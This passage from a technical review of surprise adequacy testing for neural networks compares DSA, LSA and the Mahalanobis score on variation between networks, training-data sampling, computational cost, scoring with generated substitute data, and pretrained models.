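DSA was better than LSA on average and varied less between networks. On the corrupted images, DSA ranged from 0.828 to 0.842 and LSA from 0.758 to 0.795, so the ranges did not overlap. On the adversarial images, LSA ranged from 0.882 to 0.963, so a study with a single network could have made it look mediocre or very good.

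LSA also has a setting that DSA lacks, the bandwidth, which determines how far each training trace's influence extends in the density estimate. Weiss and colleagues found that the bandwidth strongly affected both the average result and its variation between networks.

Their results suggest caution about small differences in studies that trained only one network. Two scores computed on the same network share some of the random variation, so the difference between them can be more reliable than either score alone. But DSA values from two papers could easily differ by 0.01 by chance.

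The figures measure how well DSA separates two whole sets of images, but they don't show whether every network ranks the same images first, which matters to someone who will label only the top few hundred. The study also used only one network design and one clean, simple dataset, and Weiss and colleagues call for repeating it on noisier data.

### Using a sample of the training data

With a third of the training set, DSA detected adversarial images almost as well as with all of it. The loss in ROC-AUC was less than 1% for uniform sampling and near-duplicate removal, and less than 2% for least-surprising-first sampling. On corrupted images, all three methods worked well, and uniform sampling was slightly better. LSA needed about half the training set to do comparably well.

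Uniform sampling is the simplest and fastest of the three, so there is no reason to use anything else on MNIST. But MNIST contains few bad images, so removing outliers can't help much there. Least-surprising-first sampling might do better on a messy industrial dataset.

In 2023, Kim and colleagues tested smaller samples on more datasets, but measured something different. They drew random samples, ranked the inputs by the resulting scores, and calculated the rank correlation with the ranking from the full training set. A correlation of 1 means the same order. These are the DSA results, averaged over 20 samples:

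| Data | Correlation with 10% | Correlation with 30% | Correlation with 50% | Time with all data | Time with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 494 s | 44 s |
| House numbers | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1,805 s | 135 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 432 s | 42 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 333 s | 39 s |

A random 10% sample leaves out the original reference point for about nine test inputs in ten. The correlations are high given this loss, which suggests that the ranking depends more on where an input lies relative to its class than on which example is nearest. Still, DSA was more sensitive to sampling than the other surprise scores on the first three datasets, where LSA and the Mahalanobis score kept correlations of at least 0.94 when using 10% of the data.

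The sampled ranking can differ from the full ranking and still find errors equally well, because the full ranking is far from perfect. A correlation of 0.80 between the two rankings therefore doesn't mean that sampling makes DSA 20% worse. Kim and colleagues did not measure how many errors the sampled rankings found.

Sampling changes the scores more than their order. In the two-dimensional example, removing the training example at (0, 0) makes (0, 3) the reference point for all four inputs, with a $dist_b$ of 5. The scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise from 0.25 to 0.63, that of $x_4$ rises from 0.625 to 0.78, and that of $x_3$ falls from 10 to 8.02, but the order does not change.

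Removing training examples can never shorten $dist_a$, because no remaining trace is closer than the original nearest one. $dist_b$ can grow or shrink when the reference point changes. A tester who set a threshold or a coverage ceiling with the full training set therefore has to set it again for the sample.

### Running time and memory

Without shortcuts, scoring an input takes one search through the stored traces of the predicted class to find the reference point, and another through the traces of all other classes to find $dist_b$.

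MNIST has 60,000 training images, or about 6,000 per class. For each test image, the first search takes about 6,000 comparisons and the second about 54,000, so scoring 10,000 test images takes 600 million comparisons.

The second search is often unnecessary, because $dist_b$ depends only on the reference point and the program can reuse a stored value.

Calculating $dist_b$ for every training example in advance saves computation only when there are enough test inputs. For MNIST it takes about 1.6 billion comparisons, even if the program uses each distance for both of the examples it connects. It then saves 54,000 comparisons per test image, so the total is lower only after about 30,000 test images. With a smaller test set, it is better to calculate $dist_b$ only when an example first becomes a reference point. A deployed system that scores inputs continuously would soon score enough of them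 to justify calculating every $dist_b$ in advance.

The trust score can't use this shortcut because both of its distances start at the test input, which is new each time. Without a density filter, it needs 60,000 comparisons for each MNIST image, while DSA with stored distances needs 6,000. The difference grows with the number of classes. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, so DSA would need about 1,300 comparisons per input and the trust score about 1.28 million. Ouyang and colleagues' DSA1 has the same disadvantage as the trust score.

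Better programming can save a lot of time even without stored distances. Weiss and colleagues rewrote the original program to handle many inputs at once, use several processor cores and run each input through the network once instead of twice. On a desktop computer, scoring the 10,000 MNIST test images took 2 minutes and 12 seconds with the original program and 4 seconds with the new one, which was about 33 times faster. On a laptop, the time fell from 4 minutes and 44 seconds to 13 seconds. These times exclude preparation, and each comes from a single run.

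Processing test inputs in batches can take a lot of memory. Weiss and Tonella give an example with 60,000 training traces of 1,600 numbers each, which take up 384 megabytes at 4 bytes per number. If 8 threads each process 32 test inputs at once, and the program stores the difference between every test trace and every training trace, it needs 256 times as much memory, or 98.3 gigabytes.

A program can avoid storing all those differences by using the identity

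$$\lVert a - b \rVert^2 = \lVert a \rVert^2 + \lVert b \rVert^2 - 2\, a \cdot b.$$

It then has to store only one number for each pair of traces, about 61 megabytes in this example, in addition to the traces themselves. But rounding errors can matter when two traces are almost identical.

DSA took 1,060 seconds to rank an MNIST test set in Weiss and Tonella's experiments, compared with the 4 seconds that Weiss and colleagues had reported a year earlier. The two studies used different computers and test sets, and possibly traces of different lengths, so the times aren't directly comparable. The Mahalanobis score took 60 seconds in the later study. It uses only the average trace and a table of how the neurons vary together, so the time per input doesn't depend on the size of the training set.

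Kim and colleagues recommended the Mahalanobis score for general use in 2023 because it takes much less computation than DSA. However, it was worse than DSA at finding errors on all of Weiss and Tonella's test sets. If someone is going to spend days labelling the selected images, DSA's better ranking is worth 17 minutes of computing. But softmax confidence was both faster than DSA and better at finding errors in the same study.

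Approximate search reduces the number of comparisons without discarding any training examples. One common method groups similar traces into clusters in advance. With 6,000 traces in a class, the program might make 75 clusters of about 80 traces each. It compares a new trace with the 75 cluster centres and then with the traces in the five nearest clusters, which takes about 475 comparisons instead of 6,000. For DSA, the tester needs a separate set of clusters for each class, because the reference point must belong to the input's predicted class.

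If the true nearest neighbour is in a cluster that the program skipped, the program uses a trace that is farther away, so an approximate $dist_a$ can be too large but never too small. The DSA can still be too low if the substitute trace has a larger $dist_b$. Searching more clusters makes these mistakes rarer but takes longer.

### Scoring without the training data

A company that buys or downloads a trained network may not have the training data, which can be private or copyrighted. In *DANDI*, a DeepTest workshop paper, Kim and Yoo (2025) try to solve this by generating substitute training images with Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from text descriptions.

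For each class, the tester prompts Stable Diffusion with "A real image of" followed by the class name, and repeats this with different random starting points to get varied pictures. The network's activation traces for these pictures then replace the training traces. The experiments used LSA, not DSA.

Kim and Yoo ranked the same real test images twice, computing LSA once from generated images and once from the real training data. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.881 over the ten CIFAR-10 classes and 0.852 over 15 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 0.712 for frogs to 0.969 for cats.

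Some of the differences came from the class names. The CIFAR-10 class "truck" includes only large trucks, but Stable Diffusion may also have produced pickup trucks. Asking for "a big truck" raised the correlation for that class from 0.783 to 0.820. A tester without the training data might not know about such a rule and so might miss the problem.

They also disturbed the weights in copies of the networks and checked whether the rankings helped to expose the resulting faults. With the 100 highest-ranked images of each CIFAR-10 class, the generated data exposed faults in nine of the ten classes and the real data in eight. The generated data evidently did about as well as the real data, since a difference of one class is too small to favour either.

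These results may not carry over to DSA, because it depends on the exact positions of two traces, while LSA combines the influence of many. The CIFAR-10 network classified 82.6% of the generated images correctly, compared with 77.1% of the real test images, which suggests that the generated images were more typical of their classes. If so, they would include few examples near the edge of a class. An unusual real test image would then be farther from its reference point, and the gaps between classes would look wider than they are. Because both distances would grow, it is hard to predict whether their ratio would rise or fall.

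Even for LSA, the generated and real data often gave scores in different ranges, so a tester could rank inputs with the generated images but could not apply a threshold set with the real data.

### Large pretrained models

Many current systems start from a large model that another organisation has trained on a huge dataset, and adapt it to a particular task. The original data are usually unavailable, but the tester may have the smaller dataset used for the adaptation and can compute DSA from that. Asgari and colleagues tested DSA on such adapted models, some with about seven billion weights.

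A high score then means that an input is unlike the adaptation data. The input might still resemble something in the original collection, so the model might handle it well. A high DSA could therefore be a weaker sign of error here than in a network trained from scratch.

Transformers also complicate the choice of layer. They process text as a sequence of short pieces and produce a separate set of activations for each piece, so the tester has to pick one set or combine them. Asgari and colleagues left out measures based on transformers' internals partly because there was no uniform way to make such choices across the designs they tested.

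For images, nearest-neighbour distances work well with a good pretrained model. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports results for a class-free nearest-neighbour score, of the kind that Sun and colleagues proposed, on DINOv2, a model that learned from images without labels. The familiar images came from ImageNet. The comparison below is with MCM, a method that uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and compares each image with the class names. These are the ROC-AUC values:

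| Unfamiliar images | Nearest neighbours with DINOv2 | MCM with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (nature) | 0.977 | 0.946 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.882 | 0.926 |
| Places (scenes) | 0.902 | 0.898 |
| Textures | 0.927 | 0.861 |
| Average | 0.922 | 0.908 |

Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score averaged 0.844 on the same four kinds of images with an ordinary ImageNet classifier and 0.909 after contrastive training. This kind of score evidently depends heavily on the activations. The results don't show how well DSA would do with DINOv2, because the class-free score has no equivalent of $dist_b$ and the experiment tested how well the score detects unfamiliar images, not errors.

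DSA could need less computation and give more stable scores across training runs in the common case where a developer leaves a pretrained model's layers unchanged and trains only a new output layer. Only the predicted classes can then differ between runs. The traces in the unchanged layers stay the same, so the tester can store them once and reuse them for every new version of the classifier.
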